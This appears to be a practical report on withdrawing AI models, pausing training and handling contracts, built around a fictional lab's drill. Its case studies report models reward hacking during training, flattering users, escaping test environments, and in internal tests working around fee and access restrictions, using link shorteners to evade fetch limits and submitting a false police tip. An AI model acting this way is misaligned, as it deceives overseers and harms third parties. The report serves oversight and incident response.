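The players in Larkfield's drill can order a withdrawal in one sentence, but engineers then have to carry it out on every system that runs the model, and later undo it. Switching the model off is often the quickest part. Finding every copy, keeping customers' software working and bringing the model back safely can take much longer.

OpenAI took about 24 hours to replace a faulty version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty software update within 78 minutes in July 2024, but its customers were still repairing their computers days later.

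### Withdrawing a model step by step

Engineers first need a list of every place the model runs. The lab should write it before an emergency and correct it after each drill. A large lab's list would include:

- The lab's own apps, on the web, phones and desktops.
- The API. Some customers' programs request the model by its exact name. Others use a general name, which the lab points to whichever version is current.
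- Cloud resellers. Large cloud companies sell access to the model through their own services, sometimes under a different name, and may have to remove it themselves.
- Internal tools. Staff may use the model to write code, and the lab may use it to watch for misuse. In that case, a withdrawal would also turn off a safeguard.
- Agents, which are programs in which the model works through a long task alone. Some will be in the middle of one.
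- Special versions, such as those that customers have fine-tuned or that outside testers use with weaker safeguards.

The engineers then refuse new conversations, agent tasks and fine-tuning jobs, and hold back queued requests. Someone whose conversation ends early usually loses little, but an agent might be halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database. If the agent itself is dangerous, the engineers should stop it immediately. If the problem is a jailbreak that few people know, they could give other customers' agents a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point.

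The natural time to interrupt an agent is after it decides on an action and before it carries it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that does this during hacking tests. If the model tries to escape the test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Passing a half-finished task to a weaker fallback model is riskier, because the fallback may misunderstand what the first model has already done.

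Next, the engineers send ordinary requests to the fallback model, which needs enough computing power to handle them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers diverted some requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the company knew that the switch worked. But they diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. If every Fable 5 user had moved to Opus 4.8 after the withdrawal in June 2026, the older model would have received at least 20 times as many diverted sessions.

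Suppose Larkfield's fallback is an older model called Finch. At busy times Lark receives 8,000 requests a second and Finch receives 2,000. Finch runs on 250 servers, each of which can handle ten requests a second. If Lark is withdrawn, Finch will receive all 10,000 requests a second and need 1,000 servers. Larkfield can use the machines that ran Lark, but if engineers can load Finch onto only 50 of them every ten minutes, adding the other 750 will take two and a half hours. At first, three-quarters of requests will fail. Customers' programs may make this worse by automatically retrying, and two retries for each failure could nearly triple the number of requests.

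Larkfield therefore has to decide whether to turn Lark off before Finch is ready. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, it should probably turn Lark off at once, reserve Finch for emergency services and show everyone else an error message. If the danger is less immediate, it could gradually move customers to Finch. Before relying on Finch, the engineers should also try the jailbreak on it.

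The team then checks that the model is really off. Test accounts on every app and cloud service should request the model each minute, and every request should fail. Billing records should show no new use, and the servers should no longer have the weights loaded. These checks can reveal a copy that everyone forgot, whereas an engineer's own screen may show only the systems on the list.

The engineers also need to preserve the logs, ideally before they shut down any machines. They suspend automatic deletion, save the model's settings, and record who ordered each step and when. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and then deletes almost all of it, so a lab with the same rule could lose the first evidence of a problem that it discovers a month late. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic used old records to look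 for cases in which models under test had reached the open internet.

### Weights that anyone can download

A lab can't withdraw a model whose weights it has released, because anyone with a copy can run it offline, pass it on or train it further. The lab can delete its own download page, ask hosting sites to remove copies and change the licence for future users, but these steps don't turn off copies already on other people's computers.

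In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies continued to circulate. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o two years later, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that the company could not have rolled back an open-source model.

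A drill for a model whose weights have been released should therefore focus on what the lab can still do. Staff can practise contacting the biggest hosting sites, warning people whom attackers might target, and publishing a filter or other protection. The most important decision comes before the weights are released, when the lab can still withhold them.

### Pausing a training run

Pausing a training run is easier because the model has no customers yet. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other information needed to resume training. To pause, engineers save a final checkpoint, check that it loads, and stop the machines. They should also restrict access to the checkpoint so that nobody can run the model during the pause.

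Labs get plenty of practice at stopping and restarting training runs because hardware often fails. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of one training run, of which 419 were unplanned. After each one, the engineers wanted to restart as quickly as possible. In a safety pause, they would have to leave the run stopped. At $2 an hour per chip, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, although the lab could use some of them for other work.

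Reinforcement learning takes more care to stop. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks in simulated settings called environments and earns rewards for success. The model may be running code or using other software when the order to stop arrives, so engineers have to shut down those programs as well.

They may also have to go back to an earlier checkpoint. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without properly doing the task. It had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to score better on a reward for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits and changed the training environments.

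Two months later, the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs. This was less drastic than stopping all training, and it suggests that a lab can pause only the part of its work it distrusts.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, and it also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) together give this timeline:

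- Thursday 24 April. OpenAI started the update.
- Friday 25 April. The update reached everyone.
- Sunday 27 April. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.
- Monday 28 April. OpenAI started restoring the previous version.
- Tuesday 29 April. Free users had the old version back by morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

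The new system prompt was a useful interim fix because OpenAI could change the text without replacing the model. The company said the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. The same method would probably work less well against a jailbreak, since attackers are trying to get around the model's instructions.

OpenAI said the full rollback took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems. This should have been a fairly easy rollback, since the old version had been serving the same users less than a week earlier. OpenAI might have moved faster if the problem had been more urgent. Even so, a lab that expects to complete a rollback in an hour should have a test result to support that estimate.

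OpenAI had some warning before the launch. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In a trial comparing the old and new versions, the small group of users who received the new one seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

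The episode led OpenAI to change its launch rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely or when user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", and OpenAI published a fuller one on 2 May.

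These rules could also apply to restarts. A repaired model may pass every automated test while an experienced tester still thinks something is wrong. In a drill, the organiser could ask one tester to voice this doubt, with no data to support it, and see whether anybody asks for more detail.

### CrowdStrike's slow recovery

CrowdStrike's software watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then, about 8.5 million computers had been affected. They made up less than 1% of all Windows devices but included machines at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

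The withdrawal protected computers that came online later, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. Some of them kept crashing before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a workaround for these machines, which technicians often had to apply by hand, one computer at a time. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that the number of its Windows installations online was back to about 99% of the earlier level by 5 pm Pacific time on 29 July, nearly eleven days after the withdrawal.

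The update had passed an automated check that contained a bug. CrowdStrike had trusted the check partly because earlier updates of the same type had caused no problems. It released major new versions in stages but had not done so with these smaller updates. Afterwards, it promised to send these updates to a small group first and to test rollbacks.

A lab that hosts its own model is in a better position, because its customers don't have to repair crashed computers. But their software may stop working if it depends on a particular model, and withdrawing the model won't undo mistakes an agent has already made in their files. The organiser of a drill should therefore record both when the model was switched off and when customers could work normally again.

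### Testing the procedure on live systems

Google has deliberately broken its own systems since 2006 in a yearly programme called Disaster Recovery Testing. Kripa Krishnan, who ran it, described one test in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) in which a data centre needed emergency fuel for its generators, but the staff didn't know who could approve the purchase. Someone offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. A lab's engineers could face the same problem if they need to rent servers for the fallback model at midnight.

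Live tests can also go wrong. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes a test in which Google blocked access to one database out of a hundred to see which services depended on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to reverse the change, but the reversal failed, and they had to restore access by another method, which they did within an hour. They had never tried the reversal on a practice system. Google now requires thorough testing of rollbacks before large tests.

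The same caution would suit an AI lab. Engineers should first practise on a copy of the system and then on a small share of real traffic, during working hours, with a written limit on errors that ends the test. They should leave out emergency services and other safety-critical customers. These are reasonable starting points for each step:

| Step | Test live | Simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Find every copy | Compare the list with a day of traffic and billing records | A hidden copy that an intruder is running |
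| Freeze new work | Refuse new sessions from staff accounts for ten minutes | A freeze for all customers |
| Stop agents | Stop agents doing harmless tasks for staff | Agents handling payments or medical records |
| Switch to the fallback | Divert 1% of ordinary traffic for ten minutes | The full load, using copies of old requests |
| Confirm that the model is off | Retire an old, little-used model everywhere | Withdrawal of the main model |
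| Preserve logs | Suspend deletion for one day's records and retrieve a sample | A search for a real attacker |
| Pause training | Stop and restart a small run | A long pause in the biggest run |
| Respond to a fault in released weights | Check the contact details for hosting sites | Everything else |

Diverting 1% of traffic shows that requests reach the fallback, but not that it could handle 100 times as many. Engineers can test the fallback's capacity by sending it copies of old requests, with private information removed, and discarding the answers. Retiring an old model is also a chance to practice with little extra work, since labs retire models anyway. Each time, they can check whether their list was complete.

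### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

In October 2026 Anthropic imposed a partial halt on itself. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, the tests it runs to learn what its models can do and how they behave. Customers could still use Claude, so the halt mainly affected Anthropic's researchers, who could no longer test models on real websites.

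Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described how Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Claude had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported over the summer.

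On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Nobody spotted the problem for two months, according to *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*).

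The delay may have come from how Anthropic monitored its tests. In August it said it had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. A small model visiting random web pages may not have seemed risky enough for closer attention.

Switching a model off in an hour helps little if the lab takes two months to notice the problem. Larkfield's scenario starts with an email from a researcher, so it doesn't test how quickly the lab notices. The organiser of another drill could put a harmless fake record of misbehaviour in the monitoring system, tell one senior person, and time how long the staff take to find it.

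### What should justify a restart?

Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that the October suspension would last until Anthropic could guarantee control of its agents. If Anthropic meant this literally, it might never restore access, because no test can guarantee how a model will behave. If it meant a looser standard, staff would need to know what evidence would be enough.

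Anthropic set clearer conditions after its summer incidents. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and let them resume once testers agreed to a list of practices. These include running tests without internet access by default, checking the isolation before each test, stating clearly what the model may do, and monitoring it throughout. Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and restarted most of it with a new classifier. Some environments stayed off until a person could review them. An outsider could check whether Anthropic met these conditions, although meeting them doesn't prove that the tests and training are now safe.

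Larkfield should write its own conditions before a halt or in the first few hours. They would guide the executives who can end a halt early and the committee that can extend it. Before Lark returns after a jailbreak, Larkfield should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Can engineers reproduce the problem and explain its cause?
- Have people who didn't build the repair tried to break it, including whoever reported the jailbreak?
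- Has someone searched the logs for earlier misuse?
- Does the repaired model still do ordinary work well?
- Can engineers switch it off again, and do they know how long that takes?

If the halt was a false alarm, Larkfield would have nothing to repair, but it would need evidence that the warning was wrong, such as proof that the jailbreak works only on special testing accounts.

Engineers can estimate how many tests they need. If a jailbreak works in a fraction r of attempts, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3 divided by r. To be fairly confident that the true success rate is below one in 1,000, Larkfield would need about 3,000 attempts, all of which fail. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried, and real attackers will look for others.

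The model should then return in stages, perhaps to staff first, then to 1%, 10% and 50% of users, and finally to everyone. Suppose Lark has 20 million conversations a day and still gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000. At the 1% stage, it would give about two dangerous answers a day. The chance of seeing none is 14% on the first day but only about 2% over two days, so two days would be a sensible minimum for that stage.

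This works only if the monitoring can detect dangerous answers. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users and still missed the sycophancy, because it was measuring whether they liked the answers. Larkfield needs to monitor for the fault that caused the halt and have people read a sample of conversations. It should keep monitoring for several weeks after the full return, with enough servers ready for Finch to take over again. It should also decide beforehand what result would send Lark back a stage.

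### Pressure to restart

Executives are more likely to ask whether Larkfield really needs 3,000 tests, or to propose restoring Lark for a few big customers while the tests continue, than to openly suggest ignoring the evidence. The safety officer may agree to sign "provisionally". Someone may demand proof that Lark is still dangerous, although the agreed conditions require evidence that the repair works.

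Pressure can also affect decisions lower down in an organization. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for too long. It didn't say why, but it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and people with a long queue of warnings have an obvious reason to close them quickly.

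To test this in a drill, the organiser could move the clock to 40 hours after Lark's withdrawal. The jailbreak has failed in 2,400 attempts on the repaired model, and the remaining 600 will take five hours. Each player privately writes down the chance that Lark is still dangerous. The sales director then announces that the halt has cost $33 million and that a rival has just launched a new model, and each player privately writes down the chance again.

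The announcement gives the players no information about whether the repair works, so those estimates shouldn't change. If the estimates fall, the players are probably letting the cost influence their judgement of the danger. They may still argue that waiting has become too expensive, since the decision should take the cost of a halt into account. They would have a decent argument here, because 2,400 failures already suggest a success rate below about one in 800. Observers should record who proposed changing the condition, what reason they gave, and whether they would have accepted 2,400 tests at the beginning.

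Some players may make the opposite mistake and refuse to restart the model even after the evidence meets every condition, because they don't want to approve a model that later causes harm. The organiser can run the scene again with all 3,000 tests complete and no successful attack. A safety officer who then asks for another 3,000 tests should have to name the risk those tests would address.

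## Contracts, customers and lost revenue

In that drill, the sales director announces that the halt has cost $33 million, but the figure covers only Larkfield's missed sales. Customers may also demand compensation or leave, and investors may ask why nobody warned them. The big labs' standard contracts let customers claim little, especially if a government ordered the halt. They protect a lab less well if it decides for itself to withdraw a dangerous model from customers who have done nothing wrong. Even customers who can't sue can leave, and losing a few of them permanently may cost a lab more than the halt did.

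### What the standard terms allow

The *Commercial Terms of Service* let Anthropic suspend a business customer's access if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk or under attack, that the customer has broken the rules, or that the law prohibits the service. Anthropic may also suspend access if the service becomes materially more expensive to provide or if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. It promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and restore access, but accepts no liability for the consequences.

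OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 is narrower. OpenAI may suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules, or if a suspension is necessary to stop a "Security Emergency". The agreement defines a Security Emergency as use of the service, by the customer or its users, that could reasonably lead to harm. A hospital whose own use is safe doesn't fit the definition just because strangers have found a jailbreak. OpenAI must also make reasonable efforts to keep any suspension narrow.

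In 2025, Google's cloud terms allowed it to suspend service immediately to obey the law, stop unauthorised access, or protect its services and other customers. As with the other two companies' terms, it is unclear whether this covers a model that endangers the public but works normally for paying customers.

A lab could answer that it never promised any particular model. Anthropic's terms let customers use its "Services" without naming a model. If Claude Opus 4.8 stays online, Anthropic can argue that withdrawing Fable 5 isn't a suspension. The argument is weaker against a customer whose order form names the model or who has paid to fine-tune it.

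Labs routinely retire old models, and give more notice when they do. In 2025 Anthropic's developer documentation promised at least 60 days' notice. Google promised 12 months' notice before discontinuing a cloud service, unless it offered a similar replacement, with exceptions for legal requirements and serious security risks. OpenAI's agreement sets no notice period for retiring a model. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who has five business days to give 30 days' notice of leaving. A lab that withdraws a model in an emergency and later decides never to restore it could therefore face a dispute over whether it gave the required notice.

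Customers who lose a model have few remedies. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard agreement provides compensation for downtime. OpenAI's mentions "service credits", but these are prepaid or promotional balances. Both labs limit their liability to about the last 12 months' fees and exclude lost profits. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute. Cloud companies often sell service-level agreements, which return part of the monthly bill if a service is unavailable for too long, but these commonly exclude events outside the seller's control.

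A dispute would also take longer than most halts. The two sides must try to settle it informally for 45 days under Anthropic's terms, or 60 under OpenAI's, before either can go to arbitration. An 18-day halt would be over by then. But Anthropic's terms let either side ask a court for an urgent order, so a hospital might ask a judge on the first day to order the model restored.

### Ordered and voluntary halts

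A lab's best excuse for cutting off customers is a government order. Such an order fits the suspension clauses and probably also counts as force majeure, an event beyond a company's control that excuses it from performing a contract. OpenAI's force majeure clause lists "governmental action". A lab that withdraws a model by choice can hardly claim that the decision was beyond its control.

Even an order may not excuse every suspension. The June 2026 order covered only foreign persons, so an American firm with an all-American staff could argue that nothing prohibited its access. Anthropic's clause probably defeats this argument because the company needs only a reasonable belief that the law prohibits the service. OpenAI's clause applies when the law requires a suspension, which leaves the customer more room to object. Customers of either company might also argue that the lab brought the order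 on itself by launching with weak safeguards.

An official request is harder to classify. If Anthropic had agreed to withdraw Fable 5 at 3 pm on 12 June, while officials were still only asking, no order would have prohibited the service. The company would have had to justify the suspension by citing an attack whose seriousness it disputed. The contract therefore gave Anthropic a small reason to wait for the order, which is a bad incentive when the danger is real.

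A lab could remove that incentive with a contract clause allowing it to suspend a model for everyone whenever its safety officer reasonably believes continued use could seriously harm anybody. Customers are more likely to accept the clause if the lab also promises them a fallback model and a fair credit.

Without such a clause, a customer's lawyer may call a voluntary halt "wilful", and OpenAI's limit on liability doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An arbitrator probably wouldn't treat a halt to protect the public as misconduct, but might if the evidence of danger turned out to be poor. California law governs most of these contracts outside Europe, and it doesn't let companies limit their liability for wilful injury. But the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rule doesn't extend to an ordinary breach of contract.

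### Resellers and reserved capacity

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud company. Those that use Google's Vertex service also have a contract with Anthropic, under terms that Anthropic (2024) published. After a halt, a customer might therefore get a credit from one company and nothing from the other. The cloud company could owe money for a halt it didn't order, so the lab and each cloud company should agree in advance who switches the model off, how quickly, and who pays any credits.

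Customers with reserved capacity pay in advance for a fixed amount of computing power, often for a particular model. Suppose a firm pays Larkfield $1 million for 30 days of Lark, and Lark is offline for 18 of them. The firm has paid $600,000 for those 18 days. If it uses the fallback model, Finch, the same amount at half the price, it receives $300,000 of service. Larkfield could offer the other $300,000 as a credit or as nine extra days of Lark.

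Standard terms are less generous. OpenAI's fees are generally non-refundable, and customers can't cancel a minimum spending commitment. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, found the same clauses in the version dated 1 January 2026. Under the May 2025 agreement, the unpaid part of a commitment falls due immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer ends it "for cause". It is unclear whether OpenAI's withdrawal of a model would count as cause, so a customer with a large commitment should ask for an explicit exception for this before signing.

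### Banks and hospitals

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have tested exit plans in case they lose a supplier of technology services that support critical or important functions. Contracts for these services must include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves elsewhere.

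This rule suits a planned change of supplier much better than an emergency halt. Larkfield can't keep providing Lark for months after withdrawing it as dangerous. It could promise to provide Finch during the transition, but a bank that uses Lark to detect fraud would have to test Finch on that job beforehand. Anthropic's standard terms contain no transition period and let the company end a contract on 30 days' notice, so a bank that depends on Claude for a critical function probably needs to negotiate its own terms.

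A credit on next month's bill doesn't help a hospital's patients. US hospitals in the Medicare programme must practise their emergency plans, usually twice a year, and a lab could ask those that use its model to include a sudden loss of access. A hospital that hurriedly switches to another service could also break its contract or privacy law if that service isn't covered for patient data. OpenAI's agreement, for example, forbids customers to process protected health information without a special healthcare addendum, and states that some services aren't designed for such data at all. Staff who lose access in the middle of the night will use whatever works, so the lab and the hospital need to check before a halt that the fallback is permitted.

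### The Pentagon's fear of a halt

The US Defense Department came to see a supplier's ability to halt a model as a danger in itself. Its dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, he complained that the company was trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

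In a March court filing, government lawyers called Anthropic an "unacceptable risk to national security". They argued that the company might disable its model or change how it behaves, even during a military operation, if it thought the military was crossing the company's limits. Anthropic executives replied in sworn statements that the company had no back door or remote kill switch in the military's systems and that its staff could not log in to alter the model. They said any update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider.

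Both sides may be partly right, because the answer depends on where the model runs. A customer who reaches a model over the lab's API can lose it within hours, as happened in June. Anthropic's account of a copy on a closed government network is plausible, but it implies that the company couldn't withdraw that copy if it proved dangerous. A lab should mark such copies on its list of where the model runs, and find out who could switch them off.

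The courts have not settled the dispute. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation in September and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

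A lab can safely promise customers notice where possible, a tested fallback or a refund. But if it promises an important customer that it will never interrupt the service, it gives up the ability to halt the model for that customer, perhaps without its safety team knowing.

### What customers got back in June 2026

Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and those who paid per use owed nothing for requests they couldn't make. Subscribers were worse off because they had paid for a plan that included the new model.

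*Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Fable 5 returned, some customers complained that it now refused basic biology questions. Others objected that they would soon be able to use only half of their plan's allowance on it and would have to pay extra for more. Anthropic extended subscribers' full access until 12 July, which gave them 12 days. It doesn't appear to have publicly offered refunds to business customers, and its terms probably didn't require any.

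The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to start by finding every tool that might send requests to the withdrawn models, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version and resellers' services that might keep routing requests there. Before switching to another model, a company should check that the switch wouldn't break promises to its own clients or rules on testing and data handling. It should also record when access stopped and which model it used instead.

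This was sensible advice, partly because customers faced their own legal risks. Both labs' contracts make customers responsible for obeying export rules when they give others access to the service. A company that built Fable 5 into its product could have broken the order if a reseller had left the model running.

### What investors need to know

A publicly traded lab also has to be careful about what it tells investors. US law doesn't generally require a company to announce every product withdrawal immediately, but it forbids misleading investors about facts they would consider important. A company can mislead them by describing a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. Partly for this reason, a federal appeals court let investors' claims proceed against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023.

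Anthropic warns in its prospectus that an order like June's could come again, and describes how government action might harm the company. Business Standard quotes it as predicting possible "material revenue losses" from the ban and the supply-chain designation in February, and "significant reputational harm" from measures such as the June order. The second warning seems reasonable, since Anthropic lost a new model but kept selling older ones. Investors had noticed the risk early. Four days after the withdrawal, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a problem for its share sale.

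The prospectus also describes pressures both for and against halting a model. Anthropic warns that its models may improve too quickly for its safety measures to keep up, making incidents and government intervention more likely. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that even an accident with another company's AI could hurt Anthropic. Its caution may hurt it too. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the prospectus mentions "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's position on safety. Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and a long voluntary delay would threaten that position.

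Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and reads it as ruling out a slowdown unless rivals join. If he is right, a costly voluntary halt could surprise investors. A lab that intends to halt dangerous models should tell investors so plainly before its first halt, because directors will find it easier to approve a loss that shareholders were warned about.

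Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose. This gives them some protection, since they don't have to keep a dangerous model running just because it is profitable. They need to record how they weighed these interests, which may be hard to reconstruct after a 20-minute call.

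During the halt, staff who know that a withdrawal is coming must not use that knowledge to trade shares or tell favoured investors. Anthropic may need help from engineers at Amazon and Google, which are both investors and resellers, before the public knows, so confidentiality agreements have to be in place already.

### Adding up the loss

Larkfield earns $20 million a day from Lark. If Lark were offline for 18 days, as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted, $360 million in revenue would be at stake. If customers shifted 70% of their use to the fallback, Finch, and Finch costs half as much, Larkfield would keep 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, of that revenue. That is $126 million, so it would lose $234 million, not counting credits to customers or the customers who leave.

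In general, the loss is R × d × (1 − m × q), where R is daily revenue, d is the number of days, m is the share of use that moves to the fallback, and q is the fallback's price as a fraction of the original's. The result depends heavily on m and q.

| Use that moves to Finch | Finch's price compared with Lark's | Revenue kept | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Half | $126 million | $234 million |
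| 90% | Half | $162 million | $198 million |
| 40% | Half | $72 million | $288 million |
| 70% | The same | $252 million | $108 million |

The last row might tempt a finance director, but charging Lark's price for a weaker model would give customers another reason to leave.

If all 18 days fall in one 30-day month, Larkfield bills $240 million for the 12 normal days and $126 million for Finch, or $366 million in total. If a fifth of that total comes from customers entitled to half their money back, Larkfield owes them about $37 million in credits.

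Larkfield could lose more from customers leaving than from the halt itself. If customers who provide 5% of Lark's revenue never return, Larkfield loses $1 million a day. This loss exceeds the direct loss from the halt after 234 days and reaches $365 million after a year. Larkfield should therefore worry more about keeping customers than about winning arguments over credits. A generous credit that costs $20 million would pay for itself within a year if it persuaded customers who provide 0.3% of revenue to stay.

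Lost revenue may come almost entirely out of profit, because a lab has to pay for its computers whether or not anyone uses them. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on other agreements. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion from all its models in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day, so withdrawing one model would put only part of that at risk.

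The fallback would also lower the cost of a three-day halt of Lark from $60 million to $39 million, and the break-even probability from the 1.2% calculated earlier to about 0.8%. But if departing customers also reduced revenue by 1% for a year, the cost would rise to $112 million and the break-even probability to about 2.2%. Executives who want to avoid a halt can choose a pessimistic estimate of how many customers would leave, so the finance team should write down its estimate before anyone knows which model has a problem.

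### Testing the contracts in a drill

Larkfield's lawyers could start with the list below, which assumes contracts like the standard ones above. They would need to correct it for each large customer.

| Clause | Halt ordered by a government | Halt the lab chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Covered, if the order applies to this customer | Doubtful if the customer has done nothing wrong |
| Force majeure | Probably excuses the lab | Probably doesn't apply |
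| Downtime credits | Often excluded | Probably owed, if the contract offers them |
| Minimum spending | The customer probably still has to pay | The same, but the customer has a better case for a reduction |
| Liability limit | Applies | The customer may allege wilful misconduct |
| Transition period | The lab can't lawfully continue | The lab may break the contract by stopping at once |

They should also search for unusual promises, such as an email in which a sales representative agreed never to interrupt a customer's service, because the safety officer needs to know about them before a halt. The lawyers should advise on these risks but not have the power to block a withdrawal. The organiser should record how many minutes their advice adds.

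The lab also needs a priority list of customers whose users could be hurt if the service stops. Each entry should include a contact who answers at night, what the customer uses the model for, and whether the customer has tested the fallback. Revenue shouldn't affect who is on the list. To test this during a drill, the sales director can ask to add a big retailer and see whether anyone refuses.

The priority list has to fit the available capacity. When Lark goes offline, Finch at first has room for only 500 more requests a second. If priority customers send 1,500, Larkfield has to turn away about 1,000 requests a second from Finch's existing users. Those users have contracts too, so engineers and lawyers should decide beforehand whose requests to turn away.

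Finally, an outside lawyer can act for an aggrieved client, a bank that has paid for reserved capacity. The lawyer has a real contract and an email in which a Larkfield salesperson promised "uninterrupted access". Larkfield has withdrawn Lark voluntarily. The lawyer demands that Larkfield restore Lark within two hours, threatens to go to court, and asks which clause allowed the withdrawal. Larkfield's team has 30 minutes to answer.

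In the second round, the organiser changes one fact, so that officials had asked for the withdrawal by phone. In the third, they had issued a formal order that covered only some of the bank's staff. The team's legal answer should change each time, and a second outside lawyer can judge whether it is legally sound. The organiser should also watch for anyone who tries to calm the client by promising that Lark will be back by Monday, because nobody in the room has the authority to say so.

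## Telling users, staff and the public

Many people will speak for Larkfield during a halt, including the salesperson who promises a client that Lark will be back by Monday. Support staff, engineers with social media accounts and the chief executive will all face questions, often before anyone knows how serious the danger is.

The closest precedent comes from California, where power companies sometimes cut off customers' electricity to prevent wildfires. One company handled its October 2019 shutoffs so badly that its regulator imposed a $106 million penalty, mostly for failing to warn people. The failures had mundane causes, such as missing phone numbers and an untested website. A lab should probably fix its contact lists first, then work on the wording of its statements.

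### PG&E's power shutoffs of October 2019

Strong winds can blow power lines onto dry vegetation and start a fire. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, therefore switches lines off when the forecast is dangerous enough. In a shutoff from 9 to 12 October 2019, it cut power to about 729,000 customer accounts in 35 counties. Two more shutoffs followed that month, and the larger affected more than 940,000 accounts. Many customers had no power for nearly a week.

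The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), investigated how PG&E had informed people. CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021) describes these failures:

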